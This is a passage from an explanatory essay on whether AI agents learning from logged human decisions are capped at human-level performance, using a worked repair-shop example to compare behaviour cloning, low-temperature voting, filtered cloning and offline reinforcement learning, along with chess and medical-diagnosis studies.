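# Whether learning from logged human outcomes caps AI agents at human-level performance

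## What a log of human decisions contains, and which human standard the agent must beat

Hospitals, workshops and game servers keep records of what people did and what came of it, such as the drug a doctor prescribed and whether the patient recovered, the part a technician changed and whether the machine then ran, or the moves of a chess game and who won. A computer program can learn from these records to make the same kinds of decisions. This approach is most appealing where it would be dangerous or expensive to let an untrained program practise on real patients or machines. Some researchers expect a program that has only studied human decisions to end up, at best, about as good as the humans, while others have built programs that did better than anyone in their records. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "capped at human level" to mean several different things.

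### The parts of a log

A log is a record of situations, the actions people took in them, and the results. It is fixed, meaning that nobody adds to it while a program learns from it. The people whose actions it records are its loggers. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on this kind of learning, gives the example of treatment histories, where the situations are a patient's symptoms and test results, and the actions are the tests and treatments the physician chose. An episode is one course of decisions from start to finish, such as one patient's treatment. An agent is a program that chooses actions.

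A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A doctor who orders an X-ray for seven in ten patients with a certain cough has a policy, even if she has never put it into words. The logging policy, which Levine and colleagues call the behaviour policy, is the average of all the loggers' policies, weighted by how much of the work each logger did. The value of an action in a given situation is the expected result of taking it and then following a given policy to the end. A thorough diagnostic test, for example, has little value if whoever treats the patient next ignores the finding.

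An invented repair shop is small enough to work out by hand. Anna and Ben each handle half the jobs, and the shop assigns the jobs at random, so neither of them gets the easier machines. A job has two steps. The technician first runs either a full test, which finds the fault 90% of the time, or a quick test, which finds it 50% of the time. Then the technician either patches the faulty unit or replaces it. The chance that the machine works afterwards depends on the repair and on whether the test found the fault:

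| | Patch | Replace |
|---|---|---|
| Fault found | 60% | 90% |
| Fault not found | 20% | 40% |

Anna always tests fully and patches. In 100 jobs she finds the fault 90 times and fixes 54 of those machines, plus 2 of the other 10, for a success rate of 56%. Ben always tests quickly and replaces. In 100 jobs he finds the fault 50 times and fixes 45 of those machines, plus 20 of the other 50, for a success rate of 65%. For each job, the shop's log records which test was used, whether it found the fault, which repair was made, and whether the machine worked. The agent sees only this log, so it has to estimate the percentages in the table.

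### Results, demonstrations and ratings

Without the last entry in each line, which gives the outcome, the log is a set of demonstrations. An agent can still learn from it that some jobs get a patch and others a replacement, but it can't learn that replacements work more often, because no processing can recover results that nobody wrote down. Many collections that people loosely call logs are demonstrations in this sense.

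A record can also hold results that the training makes little use of. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on transcripts of human chess games that included each game's outcome. But the models were trained only to predict the next piece of text, and nothing in the training favoured winning moves over losing ones. A reader judging a published claim therefore has to check both what the record held and how the training used it.

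Human ratings are a third kind of material, and they are easy to mistake for results. A rater marks a proposed action before anyone has tried it. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) calls this "prejudgement" and argues that it limits the agent to strategies the rater can appreciate. If a senior technician in the repair shop marked every job sheet for good practice and thought replacement wasteful, an agent trained on her marks would learn to patch, even though training on the shop's own results would have led it to replace. A human opinion can still count as a result if it comes after the action. In one of the paper's examples, a person who has eaten a cake reports whether it was tasty.

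### Copying, learning from results, and acting

Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict, and so copy, the actions in the log without using their results. It works on demonstrations as well as on full logs. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the results to look for a policy that would do better than the logging policy, and the agent takes no new actions while it learns. Levine and colleagues point out that this requires answering "what if" questions, because to do better than the people in the log the agent must at some point act differently from them, and the log shows only the results of the actions they took.

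The terms used for learning from logged data are ambiguous. "Off-policy" learning can use data from any policy, but methods called off-policy often keep collecting new data during training. "Batch" learning sometimes means learning from a fixed log and sometimes means collecting one batch after another. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a doctoral thesis, uses "offline" only for learning from a fixed dataset without collecting more data, and Levine and colleagues chose the word to avoid the same ambiguity. If an agent collected new data during training, its results are not evidence of what an agent can learn from a log alone, even if the paper's title uses one of these terms.

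Such fresh data is the agent's own experience, meaning data from its own actions and their results, in the world or in a simulator. The shop would be giving the agent this experience if it let the agent choose the test and the repair on next week's jobs and recorded the results. The agent could then try combinations that neither Anna nor Ben ever used.

### Why a clone of everybody scores the average

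Suppose a model perfectly clones the decisions in the repair log, and its only input is the current situation: a new job, a job with the fault found, or a job with the fault not found. The input doesn't include who made the decision being copied. On a new job, the model runs the full test half the time and the quick test half the time, matching the proportions in the log.

Of 100 jobs in the log, Anna and Ben have 50 each. Anna finds the fault in 45 of hers and always patches, while Ben finds it in 25 of his and always replaces. The clone copies their combined shares at each step. In 100 jobs, it finds the fault in 70, then patches 45 of those and replaces 25. In the other 30, it patches 5 and replaces 25. When it has found the fault, 27 of its patches and 22.5 of its replacements succeed on average. When it hasn't, 1 patch and 10 replacements succeed. Its total success rate is therefore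 60.5%, midway between Anna's 56% and Ben's 65%.

The match is a little surprising, since the clone doesn't behave like either technician. In about one job in five it runs a full test and then replaces, which neither of them ever did, and in another one in five it runs a quick test and then patches. Its gains on the first group cancel its losses on the second. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that the match always holds. Their proof uses the occupancy measure, which is the average number of times an episode passes through each pair of situation and action. The expected result depends only on those counts. If μ(s, a) is the count for action a in situation s, and μ(s) is the count for the situation as a whole, then the policy that takes action a with probability μ(s, a)/μ(s) has the same counts as the original mixture of loggers,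 and so the same expected result. A clone that remembered which test it had run would also score 60.5% here, because it would imitate Anna from start to finish on half the jobs and Ben on the other half.

The theorem requires that the description of the situation contain everything, apart from the action, that affects what happens next, and that loggers carry no memory from one episode to the next. (A log from loggers who were learning on the job still qualifies if each episode counts as the work of a separate logger.) The copy must also be exact, and real copies are not. In a long task, a small mistake can take the clone into a situation the log doesn't contain, where it has nothing to copy and errs again. Levine and colleagues restate a known bound showing that when the log's actions are all correct and the clone errs with probability ε per step on the log's situations, the number of mistakes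 over H steps can grow with H² times ε. If the agent can act and then receive the correct answers for the situations it reaches, the growth is only H times ε. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the first figure is 100 mistakes, which guarantees nothing because there are only 100 steps, and the second is one. These repeated mistakes hardly affect a two-step repair job, but in a long surgical procedure they might put the clone below the surgeons' average.

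When every expert is equally likely to handle every case, an exact clone of their log scores the average of their scores, so it can't beat the best of them. Zhang and colleagues prove this but leave open what happens without that assumption. A clone can then beat every expert in the log. Suppose one doctor correctly diagnoses 90% of chest cases and 50% of skin cases, another does the reverse, and the two kinds of case are equally common. If cases are assigned at random, the clone scores 70%, the same as each doctor. If the clinic instead sends each case to the doctor who is better at that kind, the log is right 90% of the time, and so is its clone. Either doctor alone would still score only 70% across all patients, so the clone beats both, but only because the log it matches already includes the benefit of the referrals.

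### Three claims behind one word

The narrowest version of a human-level cap is that an agent trained on a log cannot beat the best person whose decisions it records. In the repair shop, that ceiling would be Ben's 65%. As just described, this is a theorem for agents that exactly clone a randomly assigned log. The theorem does not cover agents that use the results or systematically depart from the log's action shares. One agent that learned from this log alone and then fixed 70% of machines would refute the general claim.

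Another claim is that the ceiling is the best covered policy, meaning the best policy whose situations and actions all occur often enough in the log to be assessed. People's skill then matters only through what they tried. The best covered policy may be far better than any logger's, or it may be the best logger's own. Suppose resetting the machine's controller would fix some faults in the shop, but neither technician ever thought of it. The log contains no resets, so an agent that learns only from the log has no grounds for choosing one. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that if the data contain no examples of the high-reward parts of a problem, it may be impossible to discover them. They then assume that the data are adequate, because an offline method can do nothing about missing examples.

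The third claim is that in open-ended work, where nobody can list the possible actions in advance and further improvement is always possible, an agent cannot keep advancing beyond people unless it gathers its own experience. Silver and Sutton make this claim, arguing that imitating humans likely cannot produce superhuman ability across many important topics and tasks because new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing human data. They conclude that agents must learn mostly from data they produce by interacting with their environment.

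People often treat evidence about one of these claims as if it settled another. An agent that beats Ben using only the shop's log disproves the claim about the best logger. It isn't evidence against the coverage ceiling, which the agent may not have reached, and it doesn't show whether an agent could keep improving for years in a field like materials research. A game program that became superhuman by playing itself is relevant to the third claim, but it doesn't show how well the same program would have done from human games alone.

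### Which human?

Even the claim about the best logger involves a choice of standard, because "human level" can mean the average logger, the best single logger, the best logger for each kind of case, or a vote of the loggers. Suppose an agent trained on the repair log fixes 63% of machines. That beats the shop's average of 60.5%, so customers would on the whole be better off. A press release could truthfully call the agent better than the shop's technicians, even though it is still worse than Ben.

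Average human performance is the right standard for an organisation that assigns work at random and wants to know whether the agent would do better. It is a poor test of whether learning from the log caps the agent at human level. If the log contains one good performer and several bad ones, an agent can beat the average by identifying the good one and copying only that person.

Zhang and colleagues use "transcendence" only for a model that outperforms every expert who generated its training data, so the standard is the best individual in the log. This definition suits chess because every player has a rating based on many games. The researchers could train one model only on games by players rated 1000 or lower and then test whether it played above 1000. Few workplaces keep such ratings. In a typical log, many people handle only a few cases, so the person with the best record is likely to be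 someone who got lucky on a small number of them.

The standard of the best logger for each kind of case is how well the organisation would do if every decision went to the person best at that kind of case. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal version that can switch between people in the middle of an episode. In each situation, its max-following policy takes the next action of whichever available policy would get the best result from there to the end. It is always at least as good as the best single policy and may be considerably better. The paper's algorithm for learning it collects data by running the available policies in the environment, so it doesn't show how to learn from a fixed log. In the example of the two doctors, an agent that is right in 80% of cases beats both, since each is right in 70%, but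 it falls well short of the 90% the clinic gets by sending each patient to the doctor who is better at that kind of case.

In the repair shop, the same standard is no higher than Ben's own performance, because the max-following policy always does what Ben does. On a new job, Ben's routine does better than Anna's, 65% against 56%, so the policy starts with his quick test. After that test, Ben's replacement beats Anna's patch whether or not the test found the fault. Running a full test and then replacing the unit would plainly do better than either technician's routine. The policy never does this because on a new job it compares the two technicians' whole routines, and Anna's ends in a patch. Even this demanding human standard can therefore be lower than what the log's figures support.

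A vote needs several opinions on the same case. The repair log has only one per job, and a vote between Anna and Ben would always tie because they disagree about everything. By contrast, many physicians independently diagnose the same written cases on the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 of these cases and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three. Individual users, including medical students, were right 62.5% of the time. The researchers then pooled independent lists, giving more weight to the diagnoses each person ranked higher. Pairs did 12.5 percentage points better than individuals, and groups of nine reached 85.6%. Groups of nine were still 19.7 points ahead when each person gave one diagnosis and the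 group could name only one, so longer lists do not explain the gain.

The same data show that some of the other standards can mean little in practice. Specialists working on cases from their own field scored 66.3%, against 63.9% for users from other fields, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. Pairs of non-specialists scored 77.7% on those cases. So if job titles decide who is "the best person for each kind of case", that standard is barely higher than the average, and pairs of non-specialists beat it. The best single logger is also hard to identify, because 36% of the users had solved exactly one case in the sample, and a ranking of individuals would put many people at 100% based on one answer.

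The choice of human standard can reverse the verdict when AI systems are compared with physicians. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, gave 2,133 cases from the same platform to five language models, among them GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Individual physicians failed to list the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases. The models failed in 34% to 54%, and four of the five did better than the average physician. Combined, the five models outscored 85% of the physicians on the cases those physicians had worked on. But pooled groups of five physicians missed the correct diagnosis in only 22% of cases, fewer than any individual model. The models are several generations old, and newer ones may well beat groups of five too, but better models would not change the gap between one physician and five.

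Those models had not trained on the platform's records, so the study is relevant to which human standard an agent must beat, but not to whether training on such records caps its performance. The study's answer key is also made of human judgement. Each case's author supplies the correct diagnosis and an editorial board of licensed professionals checks it, but the score doesn't take into account whether patients recovered. If the key is wrong about a case, an agent that gets the case right loses a point. A perfect score on such a test means full agreement with the experts who wrote the answers, so nobody can use it to show that they know better than those experts.

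Some recent evaluations compare AI models with the best human attempt at each task. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models plan machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. At least two of its 24 experts attempted each of eight tasks, and the best attempt on each became the human baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 beat this baseline, matching its scores with 2.3 times less computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Claude Fable 5.1 had a ratio of 1.68, but its interval of 0.76 to 3.81 included a tie. This kind of baseline is harder to beat than a typical expert because it can combine different people's best attempts, and choosing them afterward favors lucky ones. But it is only as strong as the two or three people who tried each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn note that the ratios would change with the skill of their experts.

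A human vote deserves more attention than it usually gets when judging whether learning from logs caps an agent's performance. An agent trained on the records of a thousand technicians has learned from all of them, so when it beats any one of them, part of its lead may come from the advantage a group has over one person. Comparing the agent with a pooled human answer removes that advantage. Where no pooled answer exists, the next most informative comparison is with the best single logger, chosen on one set of cases and scored on another. A published claim should at least give enough detail to show which comparison it relies on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires any report with a human baseline to state how many people took part and their qualifications, including the field of expertise and the education or relevant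 experience of anyone it calls an expert.

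## Work out how much averaging away human errors can add

An exact clone makes the same errors as the people it copies, and just as often. If those errors are random, a copy that leaves them out can do better than those people, even without using data on results. How much better depends on how many of the errors are random and how many are shared across people.

### A formula that predicts better than the judge it copies

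*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) found this effect in the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, and rated the patient from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to match that person's ratings as closely as possible, without using the true diagnoses. The resulting formulas agreed with the diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists did, with an average correlation of .31 against .28 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reported that 26 of the 29 psychologists did worse than their own formulas. Researchers call this judgemental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same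 name.

The formula wins because it is consistent. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same profile differently on two days, and the formula can't. Goldberg used an equation that splits a judge's accuracy r into four parts:

r = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

G is how closely the judge's formula matches the best formula for the true diagnoses. R_e is how well that best formula predicts the diagnoses. R_s is how closely the judge sticks to their own formula, and C captures any useful judgment that a weighted sum misses. Replacing the judge with the formula sets R_s to 1 and leaves an accuracy of G × R_e, so it gains nothing if the judge is already perfectly consistent. For the typical psychologist, G was .68, R_e was .46, R_s was .77 and C was .08. Inconsistency lowered the correlation by about .072, while insight beyond the formula raised it by about .046,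 and the difference is the formula's small lead.

Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. The averaged ratings reached .35, and fitting a formula to them brought no further gain, because averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency. The most accurate psychologist did better, at .39, although choosing that person after seeing the scores overstates their accuracy. The best formula fitted to the true diagnoses reached .46. The averaged ratings fell short of that because the psychologists tended to weigh the scales in the same imperfect way, which averaging can't correct. The match G was .68 for the typical psychologist and only .72 for the averaged ratings.

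Later reviews found gains of a similar size. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results from 259 judging tasks, most of them laboratory experiments. People's judgements had an average correlation of .55 with the truth, and the formulas copied from them would have had .64. The .64 was calculated from the equation, and Karelaia and Hogarth caution that only a trial on new cases can really test such formulas. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) was limited to 52 tasks that resembled real decisions, and found an average gain of .07. Copies of novices gained .12, copies of experts gained .03 (95% interval −.07 to .10), and the average gain in medicine was zero. Correcting a subset of the tasks for measurement error and similar distortions raised the estimate to .23, but an organisation comparing an agent with its staff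 would see the uncorrected scores. So if experienced professionals made the log, removing each person's inconsistency will probably add little.

Some of even this gain may come from the model's simple form rather than from the judge. Dawes compared a university admissions committee's ratings of applicants with the ratings that faculty later gave the same people as students. The correlation was .19, on only 23 students. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached .48 on the full group of 111. Nobody had fitted that formula to the committee's opinions, so its lead came from combining sensible information consistently. Results also depend on how the model is built. Dawes knew of one published exception to bootstrapping, a study in which bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies with 74% accuracy and the formulas modeled on them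 reached 72%. When Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios and refitted the formulas, 72% of the formulas beat the loan officers.

### Low temperature turns a clone into a vote

Modern clones are more flexible than a weighted sum, so they can reproduce the inconsistency of the people they copy as well as their habits. A clone assigns a probability to every possible action, and a program then draws one action at random, using a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the clone's probabilities unchanged. At a lower temperature, it raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the clone gives one action 60% and another 40%, the first action's chance rises to 69% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 98% at 0.1. Close to zero, the program almost always takes the most probable action.

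Zhang and colleagues worked out when lowering the temperature lets a clone beat every expert it copied. At temperature 1, a perfect clone of experts who share the cases evenly scores only their average. At a low enough temperature, it can beat the best expert, and it does so exactly when always choosing the most favoured action would also beat that expert. The low temperature in effect takes a majority vote among the experts, and this noise-averaging removes their independent errors.

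Suppose there are two possible actions and five loggers who err independently, each of whom is right 60% of the time. All five are right in 7.8% of cases, exactly four in 25.9%, and exactly three in 34.6%, so a majority vote is right in 68%. The same calculation gives the other entries below.

| Each logger is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
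| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% |

If each voter is right less than 50% of the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter, and adding voters lowers its accuracy further. With many possible actions the threshold is lower, because the right action only has to get more votes than any single wrong one.

The table assumes that each logger holds one settled opinion about a case. Occasional slips are easier to remove than settled mistakes. If a logger knows the right action but sometimes does something else, the right action is still the most common one in the log, so a low-temperature clone of that one person can choose it every time. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a single expert who sometimes acts at random. In the repair shop, suppose Ben meant to replace every unit but absent-mindedly patched one in ten. His success rate would drop from 65% to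 62.5%. A low-temperature clone trained on his jobs would restore the 65% but go no higher, because it would also copy his habitual quick test.

Shared errors limit how much a vote can add. Suppose that in a fifth of cases a mistake in the training manual leads every logger to the wrong action, and that in the rest each is independently right 75% of the time. Each logger is still right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote of five is now right 72% of the time, because each person is fairly reliable on the cases the mistake doesn't affect. But a vote of a thousand can't exceed 80%, whereas with fully independent errors it would almost always be right. An organisation can measure this by giving several loggers the same set of cases, including a few repeats they won't recognise, and checking the answers against a standard it trusts. How often people answer a repeated case differently shows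 how inconsistent they are, and the share of cases that nearly everyone gets wrong shows roughly where adding voters will stop helping.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory by training three models on games people played on the website Lichess in 2023. Each model had 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very small by current standards. One trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The models received each game as a string of characters, without a board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three strengths, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The researchers calculated each model's rating from the results.

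At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The first was therefore rated about 500 points above the best player in its data, and a player that far ahead would normally score more than 90% against the weaker one. The models outperformed the best players in their data only at low temperatures, as expected from the theory. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not do so at any temperature.

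Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature of the model trained on the weakest players from 1 to 0.001, Stockfish's estimate of its winning chances rose by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but in some positions it rose by more than 5. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's preferred move rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the way weak players lose, which is by playing many reasonable moves and then blundering at a critical moment. Because different players blunder in different ways, the sound move still tends to be the most common choice.

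Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because the moves in its training games were less diverse. In their account, someone rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but someone rated 1500 doesn't play like an error-prone 2000 player. They measured how widely players' moves varied in common positions and found less variety as the rating cap rose, as their explanation requires. This evidence is thin because it covers only three sets of games and leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique. A simpler possibility is that a model this small, playing without a board, couldn't get much beyond 1500 whatever games it learned from, and the results from these three models can't rule that out.

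The result refutes the claim that a model trained only to copy can never beat the best person in its data. It is weaker evidence that such a model can meet the stricter standard of beating a human vote, because it compares the model with individual players, not with a team voting on each move. Zhang and colleagues also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise. A vote can find a good move only if some players in the data already favour it.

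### When experts know different things

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outdo the experts it copies. The first is denoising, which is the vote just described. In selection, the model follows whichever expert knows the subject, and in generalisation, it combines facts that no single expert had together. The researchers tested each in an invented world of people, countries and occupations, so that the models couldn't already know the answers. They trained language models on short paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about this world, then asked the models to complete statements of fact.

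For denoising, each simulated expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a false belief about every other one. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0, but stayed close to the experts' 20% at temperature 1. A vote among experts who are usually wrong worked this well only because their errors were independent and spread over many wrong answers. Real people often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues point out, and a popular misconception can easily get more votes than the right answer if only a fifth of people know it.

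Selection can succeed where misconceptions are common, provided people say more about what they know than about what they don't. In the simulations, each expert knew either 1% or 10% of the facts and wrote mostly about those. With enough such experts, the model's accuracy came close to 100%. Abreu and colleagues also give a condition that must hold before even a plain clone, at temperature 1, can beat both of two experts, a and b:

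average over cases of (a's score − b's score) × (a's share of the log − b's share) > 0

The condition requires that the expert who is better at a kind of case tends to supply more of the log for that kind. In the earlier example, each of the two doctors is right on 90% of one kind of case and 50% of the other. If the clinic sends 60% of each kind to the doctor who is better at it, the condition holds, and a clone scores 74%, against 70% for either doctor alone. If the clinic assigns cases at random, the left-hand side is zero. The condition is necessary but doesn't guarantee success.

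Generalisation was harder. Each question required two facts known to different experts, such as the country where somebody was born and that country's capital. No expert could answer alone, so a vote among them would have failed too. A model with a billion parameters got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for guessing from which words tend to occur together. Rephrasing the training facts in varied ways raised this to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate fact before answering raised it to over 60%, because each half of the question was then something an expert had written about. The experts stated only true facts, which made the task easier than it would be with a real log. The model went beyond what any one expert knew, but the experts could have found the same answers by talking to each other. Abreu and colleagues say their scheme does not cover discovering skills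 that none of the experts have.

### Slips in long tasks

The theory behind the chess experiment assumes unlimited data in which every situation occurs. Real logs are finite, and slips in long tasks make it much harder to learn what the people recorded would do at their best. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert who follows a good policy but deviates from it with probability η at each step. The learner sees only this expert's episodes and tries to recover the good policy. In the worst case, the number of episodes it needs grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2), where H is the number of steps. With slips on 10% of steps, this factor is about 1.5 for a two-step repair job, 3.5 for a task of 10 steps and 46,000 for a task of 100.

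This is because each slip can change the course of the rest of the episode. At a 10% slip rate, only about one 100-step episode in 38,000 contains no slip. The log therefore has almost nothing about the late situations that an error-free expert would reach, and voting can't determine what to do in situations that nobody recorded. The problem is less severe in many real tasks than in this worst case, because people notice their mistakes and correct them. It also largely disappears if the expert makes no errors. Sriraman and colleagues cite recent theory showing that a clone of such an expert, trained with the right measure of error, needs no more episodes for long tasks than for short ones, provided the total score at stake stays the same. Good training can therefore sometimes avoid the quadratic growth in mistakes described earlier.

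If the learner can act and then ask the noisy expert what to do in the situations it reaches, the data it needs grows only with about the square of the number of steps. Sriraman and colleagues tried this on sums involving 31 numbers and on school mathematics problems, using programs as the expert. Learners that could ask did much better than learners with a fixed record when the expert's answers had heavy noise added, but about equally well when there was little noise. An organisation that has only its log can't get this advantage, because it depends on new expert answers about the situations the learner reaches.

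### The vote on the repair log

Averaging away the noise in the repair log can do harm. The technicians find the fault in 70 of 100 jobs, and they patch in 45 of those 70 (64%). A low-temperature clone therefore always patches when it has found the fault, although patching works only 60% of the time there and replacement works 90%. When the test has missed the fault, the technicians replace in 25 of 30 jobs, so the clone replaces too. The log is evenly split on which test to run, because each technician handled half the jobs.

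If the tie goes to the full test, the clone finds the fault in 90 of 100 jobs and fixes 54 of those machines by patching. It replaces the unit in the other 10, which fixes 4 more, for a total of 58%. If the tie goes to the quick test, it fixes 30 machines by patching and 20 by replacing, for a total of 50%. So the majority choice scores at most 58%, below both the plain clone's 60.5% and Ben's 65%.

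There was no noise to remove, because Anna and Ben each do the same thing every time. Anna's thorough test finds more faults, so she supplies most of the entries in which the fault is known, and this makes patching the most common action in them. Her repair habit is the worse one and does the most harm in exactly these cases, which is the reverse of what selection requires. Lowering the temperature then makes the clone always patch, instead of patching 64% of the time. An organisation can check for this danger by comparing the success rate of the most common action in each kind of situation with those of the alternatives, but that requires the results, which a clone doesn't use.

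A medical study that Dawes describes shows the same limit in real data. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They coded a set of features in each biopsy and then rated how severe the disease was. All the patients later died, and the severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long they survived. A formula fitted to the ratings did no better, and Kaufmann and Wittmann list the change in accuracy as −.01. But a formula fitted to the survival times, using the features the doctors had coded, did predict how long patients lived.

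## Learn from results and combine the best parts of different episodes

Like the formula fitted to the Hodgkin's patients' survival times, an agent that learns from results can pick up lessons that nobody in the log acted on. How much it picks up depends on how its training method uses the results. The simplest methods only use them to discard failed episodes, and on the repair log an agent trained this way fixes 62.5% of machines. The most sophisticated methods use them to estimate the value of every step, which raises the figure to 85%.

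### Keep only the episodes that worked

The easiest way to use results is to delete the failed episodes and train the agent to imitate the rest. If the results are scores, the agent imitates only the top-scoring share of episodes. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) call this filtered cloning in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*

On average, 60.5 of every 100 jobs in the repair log succeed, 28 of them Anna's and 32.5 Ben's. A policy cloned from only the successful jobs runs the quick test 54% of the time and the full test 46%. When it has found the fault, it patches 55% of the time, because the successful jobs include 27 patches and 22.5 replacements in that situation. When it hasn't found the fault, it patches 9% of the time. It fixes 62.5% of machines, two percentage points more than the plain clone but less than Ben's 65%.

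The gain is small because filtering keeps each action in proportion to how often people took it multiplied by how often it worked. After finding a fault, the technicians patched far more often than they replaced, so patching is still more common among the successes even though replacing works better. Lowering the temperature makes this worse. An agent that always took the most common action in the successful jobs would test quickly, patch the faults it found and replace the other units, and it would fix only 50% of machines.

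Filtering also keeps or discards each episode as a whole. If Anna finds the fault with a full test but her patch fails, the filter discards her good test along with her bad repair. Because filtering leaves less data to learn from, Kumar and colleagues expect it to do worse than plain cloning when the log already comes from an expert.

### Weight each action by its advantage

A gentler method keeps every episode but gives more weight to actions that turned out better than usual for their situation. In a slightly simplified form of the formula that Kumar and colleagues analyse, the new policy is

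π_new(a|s) = π_log(a|s) × exp(k × A(s, a)) / Z(s)

π_log(a|s) is the share of the time that the loggers took action a in situation s. A(s, a) is the advantage, which is the expected result after taking that action minus the average result in that situation. k sets how strongly results count, and exp raises 2.718 to the power in brackets. Z(s) rescales the shares to add up to 1. When k is zero, the formula gives a plain clone.

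Once the technicians have found the fault, they fix 70.7% of machines. Replacement therefore has an advantage of 0.193 and patching −0.107. With k at 10, the share of replacements rises from 36% to 92%. For the first step, the simplest estimate of the advantage uses the final results of whole jobs. Jobs that began with a quick test succeeded 65% of the time, against 60.5% overall, so the quick test has an advantage of 0.045 and its share rises to 71%.

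The resulting policy fixes 69% of machines, compared with Ben's 65%, because it still runs the full test in 29% of jobs and then usually replaces the unit. As k grows further, the policy stops running the full test and copies Ben exactly, so its fix rate falls to 65%. This happens because Anna always patched after the full test, and the method attributes the poor results of those patches to the test.

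### Ask a sequence model for a success

Another approach is to train a model to predict each action from the episode so far and the episode's final result. At run time, the user enters a good result, and the model produces the actions that tended to accompany it. The Decision Transformer is a well-known example.

If the model's only other input is the current situation, conditioning it on success gives the same policy as cloning the successful jobs, so it fixes 62.5% of machines. Sequence models usually receive the whole history as well, which lowers the fix rate in the repair shop to 60.8%. Every successful job in the log that included a full test continued with a patch, so the model patches after a full test. After a quick test, it replaces. It therefore follows Anna's routine 46% of the time and Ben's 54% of the time. If it always takes the most probable action, it follows Ben's routine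 every time.

Neither version joins Anna's test to Ben's repair, because no job in the log contains both. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, treats this as the central limitation of the Decision Transformer. The model learns to imitate sequences that occurred, so it may not reliably produce a desired combination that never occurred.

### Back values up from the end of the job

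The last method works backwards. It first finds the best action in the final step, and then judges each earlier action by the best that could follow it. The calculation repeats one rule, the Bellman update:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′|s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the value of action a in situation s, and r(s, a) is the average immediate result. P(s′|s, a) is the share of cases in which that action led to the next situation s′, and Σ sums over all possible next situations. max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action a′ available in s′. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later results count for less. In the repair shop, γ can be 1, and the only result is whether the machine works at the end.

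For a job with the fault found, the log gives 60% for patching and 90% for replacing, so the situation is worth 90%. With the fault not found, the figures are 20% and 40%, so it is worth 40%. The update then carries these values back to the choice of test:

- Full test: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%
- Quick test: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

The agent runs the full test and replaces the unit, which fixes 85% of machines. Neither technician ever did both. The agent's result is 20 percentage points better than Ben's, and it also beats the max-following standard described earlier, which does no better than Ben's routine.

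A more modest version of the method estimates the chance of success after each action if the loggers' usual mix of actions followed. It also ranks the full test first, at 67.3% against 53.7% for the quick test. Anna's own jobs succeeded only 56% of the time, but the method assumes that the test is followed by the shop's average mix of repairs instead of Anna's patches. Improving the policy once with these values is enough to find the best routine in a two-step job. Kumar and colleagues prove that in longer tasks several rounds of improvement can do much better than one, particularly when the loggers rarely took the best actions.

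### What stitching requires

Stitching means joining good parts of different episodes into a course of action that no one in the log followed from start to finish. It requires different episodes to pass through the same intermediate situation, as Anna's and Ben's jobs both pass through "fault found". The log's description of that situation must also include everything that matters for what happens next.

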